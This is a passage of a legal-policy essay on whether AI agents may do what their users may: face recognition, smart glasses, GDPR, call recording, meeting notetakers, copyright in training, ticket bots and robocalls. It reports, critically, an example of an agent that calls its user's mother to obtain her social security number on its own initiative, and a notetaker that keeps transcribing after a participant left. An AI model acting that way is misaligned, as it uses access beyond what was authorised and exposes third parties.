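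In 2021 an Illinois judge, Pamela McLean Meyerson, let the ACLU's case against Clearview continue. She accepted that the First Amendment protected some of Clearview's work, but found that requiring consent for faceprints restricted it no more than Illinois needed to protect people's privacy and security. A federal judge in Chicago also rejected the company's free-speech defence early in a related case in 2022. Neither case reached a trial. Clearview settled with the ACLU in 2022, agreeing not to offer its database to most private businesses and individuals nationwide. It could still sell to police forces outside Illinois.

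Clearview relied on a very pure form of the rule of inheritance when it argued that a company may have software look at every public photograph because anybody may look at one. But Clearview sold the ability to find out who a stranger was from his face, while a person who comes across a stranger's holiday photograph learns only what he looks like.

The law is less strict about faces that software scans and fails to recognise. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook appeared in his friends' photographs, and Facebook turned his face into a string of numbers to check whether it matched a user's. The Ninth Circuit held that the numbers were not a biometric identifier under the Illinois act because they could not identify him. An agent may therefore be allowed to search a crowd for one known face, as long as it cannot identify anyone else from the data.

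### Glasses that recognise people

In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's camera glasses with a face search engine and public databases. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) reports that they could look at strangers in public and retrieve their names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses. The glasses are now common; Meta's manufacturing partner reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025.

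The students had to assemble their system themselves, but Meta has been working on face recognition of its own. In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the glasses' phone app. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) adds that the core parts had been there as early as January. The app was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta removed the code within days, which *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) credits to public outcry.

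Meta did not give up the idea of facial recognition in its glasses. In July its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind users' top request is to know who is in the room with them. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying that they want to recognise "People I know" and are not asking for a central database of faces. People with brain injuries had asked for help remembering who they were talking to.

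This is the best argument for letting software inherit the freedom to recognise faces. Sighted people recognise their friends without anyone's consent, and the glasses would give a blind wearer an ability that most people already have. The argument works only if the glasses identify only people she knows. They would still have to examine every face in view to find her friends, which may be lawful under *Zellmer* if they cannot identify the rest. But the person across the room cannot tell whether the software has that limit or identifies strangers, as the students' version does.

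Bystanders have little besides an indicator light to tell them when smart glasses are recording. Meta's glasses show a small white light when they take a photograph or video, but their AI can analyse the surroundings through the camera without turning the light on (Kimery, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*). The light therefore warns people about recording but not about an agent that analyses what is in view and keeps only its conclusions. In a study by HateAid, a German campaign group, 61% of adults also did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*).

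Some institutions have banned smart glasses. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that New York has barred them from all 1,240 of its courts, and that Meta is testing an always-on version. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, would rather enforce existing laws against misuse and pass a general federal privacy law. That is sensible for voyeurism and harassment, which are wrong with any camera. It does less about wearers using the glasses to identify strangers, which breaks no existing law in most American states.

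### The household exemption in Europe

Clearview's argument has almost no support in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated handling of information about identifiable people even when the information is public. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview, and the Dutch fine, in 2024, was €30.5 million.

The regulation does not cover a person who only looks out of her window. It applies once her camera records people, unless the recording is a "purely personal or household activity". The EU's Court of Justice has read that exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, put up a web page about her fellow parish workers in 1998 and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The court held in 2003 that the exemption did not cover her because she had made the information available to an indefinite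 number of people.

After repeated attacks on his family's home in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the roof. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. He published none of the footage and had no monitor to watch it live, and the system recorded over old footage. In October 2007 somebody broke a window with a catapult, and the recording led the police to two suspects. One of them challenged the recording, and the Czech regulator found that Ryneš had broken data protection law. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that he could not rely on the household exemption, because his camera covered a public space. It added that the law could take account of his interest in protecting his property, his family and himself.

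In Europe, the resident may watch the street freely, but she needs a legal ground to record it, even with an ordinary camera and no agent. Stopping vandals might justify footage that the camera soon overwrites, but it is hard to see what would justify keeping a year's record of her neighbour's late evenings.

European regulators have begun to apply these rules to AI that people wear. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) treats a wearer as exempt if she shares a video only with a friend or relative, or uses the glasses to translate in a private setting. She loses the exemption if she posts the video publicly or wears the glasses for work. This is hard to reconcile with the Czech case, in which Ryneš lost the exemption even though he gave his footage only to the police. The best explanation is probably that his camera recorded the footpath continuously. If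 so, a wearer whose agent records all day is more like Ryneš than like a tourist taking a snapshot.

The EDPB states that even when the wearer's own use is exempt, the regulation still applies to the companies that supply the technology. If the glasses send a picture to a provider's AI to answer the wearer's question, the provider may be a controller, the party legally responsible for handling the data of everyone in the picture. The EDPB also warned in its announcement that makers and providers cannot transfer their duties to users.

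This is almost the opposite of the Perplexity case, where the provider could receive screenshots from inside Amazon accounts without having "accessed" anything. In Europe, a user and her provider can handle the same picture for the same purpose, and only the provider has to justify it. That rule seems right for a company that receives pictures from millions of wearers, although it may also make it harder to offer harmless services, such as describing a street to a blind person.

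Providers will struggle to get consent from strangers. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the board's view that consent requested after recording would not be valid. Providers could instead claim a legitimate interest, which requires them to weigh their reasons against the bystanders' rights. The board thought a legitimate interest would be particularly hard to show for AI training that bystanders do not expect.

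EU governments want to change the law in the providers' favour. Soares reports that they back amendments that would expressly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for AI training and drop a proposed unconditional right to object, so companies could sometimes continue despite an objection. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November 2026 to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop the company training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The groups expect a ruling by 24 December.

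Hamburg's data protection regulator concluded that if Meta's glasses had face recognition switched on, the GDPR's general prohibition on using biometric data to identify people would apply to both Meta and the wearer, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*.

### Profiles made from public pages

Mario Costeja González searched for his own name on Google and found two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. He had settled the matter years before. The newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could keep them on its website. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google could still be required to remove links to them from the search results for his name.

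The judges reasoned that a search for a name gathers facts from separate pages into a structured overview of the person, which the searcher can use to build a more or less detailed profile. Without the search engine, she could have joined those facts only with great difficulty, if at all. This is practical obscurity again, but here a person can enforce it against a private company. The right has limits, since the public may have good reason to find information about a politician, for example.

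An agent goes further than a search engine because it can read the pages and write the profile. If a landlord asks one to find out everything about an applicant, its provider seems at least as responsible as Google. But the remedy works less well against agents. Google can remove a link for every searcher at once, whereas an agent may find the notice in the newspaper's own archive. The applicant would have to object to every provider separately, and she might never learn which one the landlord used.

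The EU's AI Act is stricter about faces. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Clearview uses this method, and the ban applies even if every picture is public. Under the European Commission's guidelines, scraping is untargeted when a tool collects as many faces as it can without looking for particular people. An agent that searches for more photographs of one named man therefore falls outside the ban, though the GDPR may still restrict it.

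Regulating breadth makes sense when the danger is that anyone could look up anyone. But a rule based on breadth doesn't protect a single person whom someone is determined to find. It could also be hard to apply to an agent that searches for one named person after another until it has built a database of thousands.

### People in someone else's contacts

An agent can also learn a lot about people without seeing them. Bhatt points out in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that a user who gives an agent access to her email also gives it access to her network. The agent may infer from old messages who knows what, who replies fastest and who is likely to do as asked.

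In Bhatt's main example, an agent needs its user's social security number for a credit card application while she is in a meeting. It has learned from her messages that her mother knows the number and usually picks up the phone, so it calls her mother. The mother never installed the agent or agreed to let it model her. Bhatt also mentions a report that one user's agent called more than 80 restaurants to ask about their ingredients.

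A supporter of inheritance could reply that a good human assistant also knows which relative answers the phone, and nobody thinks the relative must consent to that. The majority in *Nader* similarly held that someone who confides in a friend takes the risk that the friend will talk. On this view, either correspondent may show a letter to a helper.

Bhatt answers that the harm comes from the agent combining messages, calendars and contacts that used to be separate. An attacker who breaks into the agent gets the whole network, along with the user's apparent authority to question the people in it. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, objects even when there is no attacker. In *The Age of the All-Access AI Agent Is Here*, she says that when someone with such an agent calls her, the agent's access to the caller's contacts, emails and calendar exposes her data too. She does not want that, even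 if the caller has genuinely consented.

Bhatt proposes that people should learn when someone else's agent holds a representation of them, see what it inferred and from what, and be able to correct or delete it. He would also have agents log each question they ask a human, and might cap the number per hour. He notes that European law already requires an organization to notify people when it gets their personal data indirectly, but he thinks no law yet covers a profile assembled by another person's agent. Under the EDPB's reasoning about glasses, a provider can be responsible for the data even if its user is exempt, so the gap may be narrower than Bhatt thinks.

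Notifying people also has drawbacks. A message to the mother would reveal that her daughter uses an agent, and perhaps what for. Notifying everyone in the resident's log would be worse, because the agent would first have to identify each passer-by. Deleting the log early would help these strangers more than notifying them.

For contacts, a lighter duty may be enough in most cases. An agent that calls the mother should tell her that it is software and whom it is calling for, so that she can refuse. The agent's provider should not combine what it learns about her through her daughter's agent with what it learns through her doctor's or neighbour's. The daughter could have told a human assistant everything she knew about her mother, but she never had access to what the doctor or neighbour knew, so an agent cannot inherit from her any freedom to combine it.

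### The freedom to record and compile

Limits on watching can also protect people who don't want their work watched. In 2007 Simon Glik used his phone to film police officers arresting a man on Boston Common, and they arrested him for it. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his right to film officers doing their job in a public place. Several other appeals courts have reached the same conclusion, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

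If the law had protected only unaided observation, Glik would have had only his memory to dispute the officers' reports. An agent could extend the benefit of recording by searching hundreds of hours of protest footage for every blow an officer struck, which few volunteers would have time to do. But these cases concern officials using public power, so they are weaker support for filming a neighbour coming home.

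Free expression can prevail over privacy even when people are inside their own homes. A New York photographer secretly photographed families through their apartment windows, exhibited the pictures under the title "Neighbors" and offered them for sale. The New York Appellate Digest's *Acclaimed Photographer’s Surreptitious Taking of Photographs of Plaintiffs Through Apartment Windows* explains that an appeals court found no violation of the state's privacy statute, which concerns the commercial use of people's names and pictures, because the statute did not cover works of art. A family in California could have relied on a law about capturing images, but they would have had to show that he could not have got the pictures without either a device or a trespass.

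*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) matters more for compilations. Pharmacies sold data firms records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and the firms turned them into reports that helped drug salespeople choose what to pitch to each doctor. Vermont prohibited the sale and use of this information for marketing without the doctor's consent, but still let researchers and others obtain it. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech under the First Amendment, and that Vermont had disfavoured particular speakers and a particular message. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he considered the law an ordinary business regulation.

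The resident can argue from the decision that her log is speech and that a law against it needs a strong justification. But Vermont had restricted what people did with records that pharmacies already held, so the Court did not consider whether a state may limit how someone gathers information. Kennedy also suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had protected the records with only a few well-justified exceptions.

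A Canadian court tried to distinguish between reading public information and building something with it. Clearview had challenged an order from Alberta's privacy regulator, and in 2025 a judge agreed with the company that the province's consent rule was too broad, because it would also restrict ordinary search engines. But he accepted the regulator's finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting images of people's faces.

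American legislators could similarly protect the neighbour by limiting how long anyone may keep a log of identifiable passers-by. The resident could still look, film an assault and give the video to a newspaper. But the limit could also restrict longer projects, such as a reporter's record of how often a judge leaves court at noon. A sensible law would exempt the reporter, but each exemption for a favoured speaker or purpose makes the law look more like the Vermont law that the Supreme Court struck down.

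## May an agent record and copy what its user may hear and read?

A person who joins a call may listen, remember what she can and repeat it later, unless she owes someone confidentiality. An AI agent on the same call can report to her afterwards only if it or its provider has stored a record such as the audio, a transcript or a summary. The law often treats remembering and recording differently, so what the agent may do depends on whether its memory counts as remembering or recording. Reading raises the same problem, because a program has to copy a page to read it.

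### An informer with a recorder

American constitutional law at first made little distinction between hearing a conversation and recording it. In *Lopez v. United States* (1963), an innkeeper tried to bribe a tax agent named Davis with $420. Davis reported the payment and carried a wire recorder in his pocket to their next meeting. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recording. Justice Harlan wrote for the majority that Davis could have testified from memory anyway, and that a suspect has no constitutional right "to rely on possible flaws in the agent's memory". According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote separately that the recording was admissible because it only corroborated Davis's own testimony.

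*United States v. White* (1971) went further. An informer, Harvey Jackson, wore a hidden radio transmitter during eight conversations with James White, a drug suspect, while government agents listened. Prosecutors could not find Jackson for the trial, so the agents told the jury what they had heard. Four justices concluded that this was not a search. They reasoned that anyone who confides in an associate risks the associate repeating it to the police, and that it makes no constitutional difference if the associate records or transmits the conversation instead. They added that a recording is often more reliable than a person's memory.

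This is a rule of inheritance for devices, since a listener's equipment may record whatever he may hear and repeat. Only four justices joined the reasoning, and four others thought the police should need a warrant. Justice Hugo Black cast the deciding vote because he believed the Fourth Amendment did not cover eavesdropping at all. A majority later treated the rule as settled in *United States v. Caceres* (1979).

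Harlan, who had written *Lopez*, dissented in *White*. He thought people would choose their words more carefully if they suspected that someone was transmitting and transcribing them, which could "smother that spontaneity" found in frivolous, impulsive and defiant talk. People speak freely partly because listeners overlook or forget most of what they hear and cannot reproduce the rest exactly. Harlan also distinguished a friend who may later repeat a remark from a stranger who is secretly listening as it is made. He objected that the four justices had considered only the risks that criminals should bear, although their rule exposed everyone to hidden listeners. In a footnote, he admitted that his new view cast doubt on part of *Lopez*.

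The four justices replied that they had seen no persuasive evidence that people who suspected a friend of informing would speak differently if they also suspected him of wearing a transmitter. Harlan thought they would, and that the point hardly needed authority. Neither side had measured the effect, but the four justices' position was easier to hold when few people would ever meet a wired informer. An agent that takes notes may be present at every meeting in an office, so even people with nothing to hide from the police have a reason to speak carefully.

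The argument from accuracy also applies more strongly to some agents than to others. A full recording can settle a dispute about who said what. An agent that keeps only a summary stores less, which may be better for privacy, but the summary may be wrong, and nobody can check it against the original.

### One person's consent or everyone's

These decisions limit only the government. Wiretapping and recording statutes set the main rules for private people. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is generally enough. Texas, New York and Washington, DC, have the same rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*. In these places, the user's agent comes close to inheriting her permission to listen. She may record the call herself or consent to an outsider listening, so it matters less whether the agent's provider legally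 counts as part of her or as an outsider.

About a dozen US states, including California, require everyone's consent to record at least some private conversations. In Germany, it is a crime to record someone's privately spoken words without authority, even for a person who was free to hear them.

California's Supreme Court explained its stricter approach in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985). A woman had asked a lawyer to listen on an extension telephone while she talked to the husband she was divorcing. She could have told the lawyer about the call afterwards, but the court held that repeating a conversation differs substantially from sharing it live with an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a mechanical device. This distinction is very close to Harlan's. The ruling also makes it hard to argue in California that a machine's listening invades nobody's privacy until a human sees the result.

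Federal law does not displace the stricter state rules. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to calls with California clients that a brokerage's staff had recorded in Georgia. An agent on a call with people in several states may therefore have to follow the strictest law that applies to any of them.

Under an exception to the federal rule, one participant's consent does not count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or tort. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit that relies on this exception against Granola, whose software transcribes meetings. The plaintiff argues that Granola's alleged violations of California law and other laws cancel the consent of the customer who turned the software on. If breaking a state's recording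 law were enough to trigger the exception, one participant's consent would no longer satisfy federal law in any state that requires everyone's consent. The exception makes more sense for a wrong separate from the recording itself, such as recording a rival to blackmail him.

### Tape recorder or separate listener?

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) prohibits reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. Courts have held that a participant does not violate this section by intercepting her own conversation, so a software provider is also exempt if it counts as an extension of her. Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and it applies to participants too.

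In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California treated the software as part of the party that used it. Noom, a weight-loss company, used a product from FullStory to record what visitors typed and clicked on its website. Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the wiretapping claim because nothing in the complaint suggested that FullStory used the data for itself. FullStory had supplied a tool, like a tape recorder, that Noom used to record its own dealings with visitors. Under this extension test, a provider is an extension of its customer unless it uses the data for its own purposes.

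Judge Charles Breyer rejected that test in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which concerned similar software on an insurance website. He pointed out that section 631 has a separate clause against using intercepted information. If a company had to use the data before it could count as an eavesdropper, that clause would add very little. He asked instead whether the provider was capable of using the data for its own purposes. A tape recorder can't do that, but a friend who listens in can, even if she never tells anyone what she heard.

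The capability test reached AI in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued over a Google product that can answer callers with a virtual agent or support a human agent, for example by passing on a transcript, as National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) explains. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 but allowed an amended one to proceed in February 2025. Google argued that it could not use the calls without its clients' permission. Lin followed *Javier* and found it enough, at that stage, that Google was capable of using them to improve its own products. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns providers that capability alone may be enough for a lawsuit to proceed, whatever they do with the data.

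Judge Susan Illston made the same choice in August 2025, in a case about a caller who ordered a Domino's pizza through ConverseNow's AI assistant (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). But one trial judge's ruling does not bind another, and Holland & Knight (2026) find no clear rule in the early rulings on generative AI, which have gone both ways.

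The capability test protects callers more dependably, because they cannot see what a provider does with a recording, and a provider that doesn't use it today may change its terms next year. But the test would fail even a provider that deletes everything as soon as the call ends, because it could have used the data while it had it. Most agents that run on a provider's servers would also fail, since a model there has to process the words in readable form.

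A provider can pass the test by making itself unable to read the data. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), an online retailer kept its customer chats on Salesforce's servers, but reading them required the password to the retailer's dashboard. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the retailer. As Duane Morris' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For Defendant On CIPA Claim* explains, the plaintiff had no evidence that Salesforce could get into the dashboard. The argument for treating an agent as its user's tape recorder would be even stronger if the agent transcribed calls entirely on her laptop.

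Liability under section 631 also depends on when a message is read. In a ruling reported in February 2026, a California state judge ended a case about a clothing retailer's chat box because the plaintiff could not show that anyone had read her messages in transit (Inside Class Actions, *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature*, 2026). Judge Vince Chhabria, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to treat collecting data and analysing it later as an attempt to read it in transit. He was concerned that doing so would merge section 631 with the section on recording, according to Perkins Coie's *Court Grants Summary Judgment to CIPA Defendant After Invoking Rule of Lenity*. An agent that transcribes a call live therefore faces more risk under section 631 than one that uploads the recording afterwards, even if both produce the same transcript.

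The argument that an agent is only the user's tape recorder helps the provider more than the user. If it succeeds, the user recorded the call herself, and section 632 still required her to get the others' consent if the conversation was confidential. Similarly, in the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the agent as the shopper's tool and so left her responsible for the access.

### Otter.ai and other notetakers

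Otter.ai makes a notetaker that joins online meetings, transcribes them and sends the data to the company. Justin Brewer sued Otter in August 2025, saying the software had intercepted his conversations (*Brewer v. Otter.ai*, 2025), and the court combined his case with similar ones. The plaintiffs say Otter recorded people without the consent of everyone present and trained its models on what they said. Otter replied that it only provides a service to the account holder or host who turns the notetaker on.

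In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai continue under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and Illinois's biometric privacy law. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), she found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a real injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their conversations, but she dismissed their computer-hacking claims. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she rejected Otter's main defence because the plaintiffs alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own business, including to develop models.

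Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates this as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper. The judge decided only that the plaintiffs' account, if true, would support their case. The plaintiffs also allege actual use, which would satisfy even the test in *Noom*, so the case may never settle which test is right. Some plaintiffs failed on another point because they called their conversations "private" or "sensitive" without describing the subject matter. The judge let them amend their complaint, and the case does not appear to have reached trial by early December 2026.

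Granola's software is harder to notice. Bleicher and Landis explain that it takes audio from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. According to the complaint, Granola advertises this as a benefit. It offers notices for other participants, but the user has to turn them on. On some plans, it also uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, and a participant without an account cannot opt out. A hidden notetaker seems more like the user's own memory than a visible one does, but hiding it also removes the warning that would let others object.

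A warning can also be too vague. A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded", but she alleges in a complaint that she was not told that SoundHound, an AI company, had answered it and would keep her words to improve its models. Her allegation is still unproven, but her consent to a restaurant's recording does not obviously let another company use her words as training data.

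Plaintiffs still need to show that an agent did something with their data. In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail and other services. The judge dismissed the case because they had said only what Gemini could learn from their messages, not what it had read, as Vivian Wen explains on the Inside Class Actions blog. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. The dismissal is in tension with *Ambriz*, since a provider's capability may make it an eavesdropper under California law and yet leave nobody able to sue it in federal court. The cases are easier to reconcile if the capability test applies only after the software has captured an actual conversation. In the Otter case the transcripts existed, whereas the users in *Thele* could not say that Gemini had read any of their messages.

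An agent can also keep recording after its user has left. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist in New Jersey, lost her job in an online meeting in February 2025. After she left the call, a notetaker from Fireflies.ai went on transcribing and later sent her the transcript. According to Clifford Chance, the transcript records a participant hoping that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man", and she has sued for sex discrimination. Her permission to listen presumably ended when she left, so an agent limited to what she could hear should have stopped then. But the transcript may prove discrimination that she could not otherwise have discovered.

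### Readers and models

Copyright law lets anyone who has lawfully obtained a book read it, remember it and write another in the same style. But it restricts copying, and a model cannot learn from a book unless somebody copies it first. American courts permit some copying as fair use, depending on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied that test to AI training within two days of each other and disagreed about how much a model resembles a reader.

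In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued over the books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use. He compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer, and likened the writers' complaint about competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. The writers had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their work.

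Alsup ruled separately on the copies Anthropic kept. He found that scanning a printed book it had bought was fair use because the scan replaced the paper copy, but that building a permanent library from pirated files was not, even if the company later trained on some of them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. Because of the settlement, his ruling on training did not go to an appeals court.

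In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 writers sued over books that Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Chhabria agreed that training had a very different purpose from reading a book for pleasure. But he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought that so many competing works could discourage people from writing, even if none of them copied anything.

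Meta still won, because the writers had offered no real evidence that Llama was harming the market for their books. The model could not be made to produce more than 50 words of any of them. Chhabria stressed that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and he left a separate claim about Meta's sharing of pirated files for later.

Alsup's comparison fits how a model learns style, but Chhabria is more persuasive about the effects. A teacher's pupils take years to learn and then write at human speed. The law's tolerance for what readers do with their memories developed when each reader could write only a few books in a lifetime, so the earlier argument about falling costs applies here too. Chhabria's theory also has a weakness, because copyright has never protected writers against competition as such. A bestselling thriller's author cannot stop hundreds of imitators if they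 copy only the general idea.

### What a user's agent may keep

Both rulings concern companies that copied books to build a product. A user who asks an agent to read an article is doing something much smaller, and older cases about private copying fit her situation better. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. An agent that saves a newspaper article for its user to read later does much the same.

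Keeping permanent copies is riskier. Texaco subscribed to a scientific journal, and one of its researchers, Donald Chickering, photocopied eight articles he was free to read so that he could keep them in his office. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court held that the copying was not fair use, partly because publishers sold licences for it. A private person without a commercial purpose would have a stronger defence, but the decision shows that permission to read does not always include permission to build an archive. An agent that silently saves every page its user opens for work would build a much larger archive than Chickering's.

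The cases about calls and the cases about books therefore depend on similar facts: whether a copy lasts, who else can use it and what it can be used to produce. In the *Cablevision* case, the appeals court held that data passing through a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was not a copy for copyright purposes. An agent that processes a page and immediately discards it does something close to human reading. Keeping the page is more like photocopying it. If the agent's provider can also use the page for other customers, the user's right to read does little to justify that use. The capability test in *Javier* gives the same weight to the provider's access to a call.

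The possible uses of a copy matter for voices as well as books. A recording of a meeting lets the user check what a colleague said, but software can also extract a voiceprint from it that identifies the colleague in other recordings. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the claims about collecting biometric voice data were among those that survived. Summaries of articles raise a similar issue. Anyone may repeat facts, but in November 2025 a federal judge in New York let news publishers continue a suit against Cohere, an AI company, over summaries that they said followed their articles closely enough to replace them. A user's agent would be safer reporting what happened than retelling the article paragraph by paragraph.

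It is much harder to say whether a copy lasts once a provider has trained a model on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can find a page of text by inspecting them. In November 2025, London's High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German songs, because simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics. The Munich court's approach is more useful to the people on a call, because they care whether the model can repeat their words to a stranger, not what form the words take inside it. If the model can repeat them, deleting the user's transcript does not undo the recording.

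## Which acts may a person do but not hand to a machine?

Besides watching, listening and reading, an agent can buy tickets, telephone strangers and agree to contracts. Lawmakers restricted machines in some of these activities long before AI agents existed. Each restriction could mean that lawmakers do not want machines to act for people. One way to check is to ask whether the person could have sent another human instead.

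### Acts that nobody can do for someone else

An American cannot send a friend to vote in her place in a public election, and the same rule excludes AI agents. Because the ballot is secret, she could not check how the friend had voted, and votes would be easier to buy if other people could cast them. Legislators can choose differently, and Britain lets voters appoint a proxy. American law also lets a voter who is blind, disabled or unable to read choose almost anyone to help her, apart from her employer or union. An AI agent may likewise compare the candidates and recommend one, and a voter may take its advice at every election.

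An AI agent may draft a sworn statement or a will, but like a human helper, it may not swear the oath or choose the heirs. A lawyer may write a witness's statement, but only the witness can swear that she believes it. In most American states, a person who cannot hold a pen may direct someone else to sign her will in her presence. But someone with her power of attorney generally cannot decide who inherits, because the will takes effect after she dies, when she can no longer correct it.

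In licensed professions, a practitioner may hand work only to someone else with a licence. A surgeon may ask another surgeon, but not her receptionist, to finish an operation. An AI agent without a licence is in the receptionist's position, except that the receptionist could go to medical school, while software can get permission only if a state creates a way to approve it. Licensing rules can therefore exclude machines in practice, even when the legislators who wrote them were thinking only of untrained people.

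### Buying too many tickets

A fan may join an online queue for a concert and buy as many tickets as the seller allows. The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, makes it unlawful to bypass a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted ticket limits or its rules on the order of purchase. It is also unlawful to resell tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part or should have known.

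Despite its name, the act never mentions bots. An earlier version, the US House of Representatives' *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), would have banned the sale of software designed mainly to get round ticket limits. The final text applies to "any person" who gets round the controls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, counts buying under fake identities as a violation.

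The FTC has rarely enforced the act. It first did so in January 2021, when it fined three ticket brokers $3.7 million after they had bought more than 150,000 tickets, according to Robertson's *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*. In March 2025 an executive order directed the agency to enforce the act rigorously, National Law Review reports. That August the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group, in what the National Consumers League called only the second enforcement in nearly a decade. A month later it accused Ticketmaster and its parent company of violating the act by reselling tickets that brokers had bought in breach of purchase limits.

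Key Investment Group and its affiliates allegedly used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, fictitious names and hundreds of SIM cards to buy over 107,000 tickets in 14 months. They argued that the Better Online Ticket Sales Act did not apply to them because they did not use bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), a federal judge in Maryland refused in April to dismiss the case. He relied on the words "any person" and reasoned that people who "work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish" can cause the same harm. He has not yet decided whether the brokers broke the law. In May, the FTC asked him to reconsider his decision to let a constitutional challenge continue, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

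The act cannot be applied to each purchase in isolation. For one Taylor Swift concert, the brokers allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, an average of fewer than six per account, which was the limit. Most of those accounts could have belonged to ordinary fans. The harm came from one buyer controlling all of them, whether through software or employees.

A fan who asks an agent to buy two tickets does none of this. But the seller may use a test meant only for humans to pass, such as picking out traffic lights in a grid of pictures. If the test protects the seller's queue, having her agent pass it may count as getting round a control, even for two tickets. If the seller uses the test only because it dislikes agents, the act probably doesn't apply, because it protects only controls that enforce ticket limits or the order of purchase. So a law that doesn't mention machines can still restrict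 them because a private company's control does.

### Calls in an artificial voice

Congress singled out machines in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Without the recipient's prior express consent, nobody may use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a mobile phone, a hospital room or an emergency line. A similar rule covers home lines. There are exceptions for emergencies and some other calls. The recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to three times that if the caller broke the rule knowingly.

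The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied this to AI in February 2024, weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in a primary. Its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), treats AI voices as artificial "because a person is not speaking them". The FCC accepted that not every AI call deceives or annoys people, but refused to exempt software that offers the equivalent of a live human agent. In its view, recipients should decide whether they want such calls.

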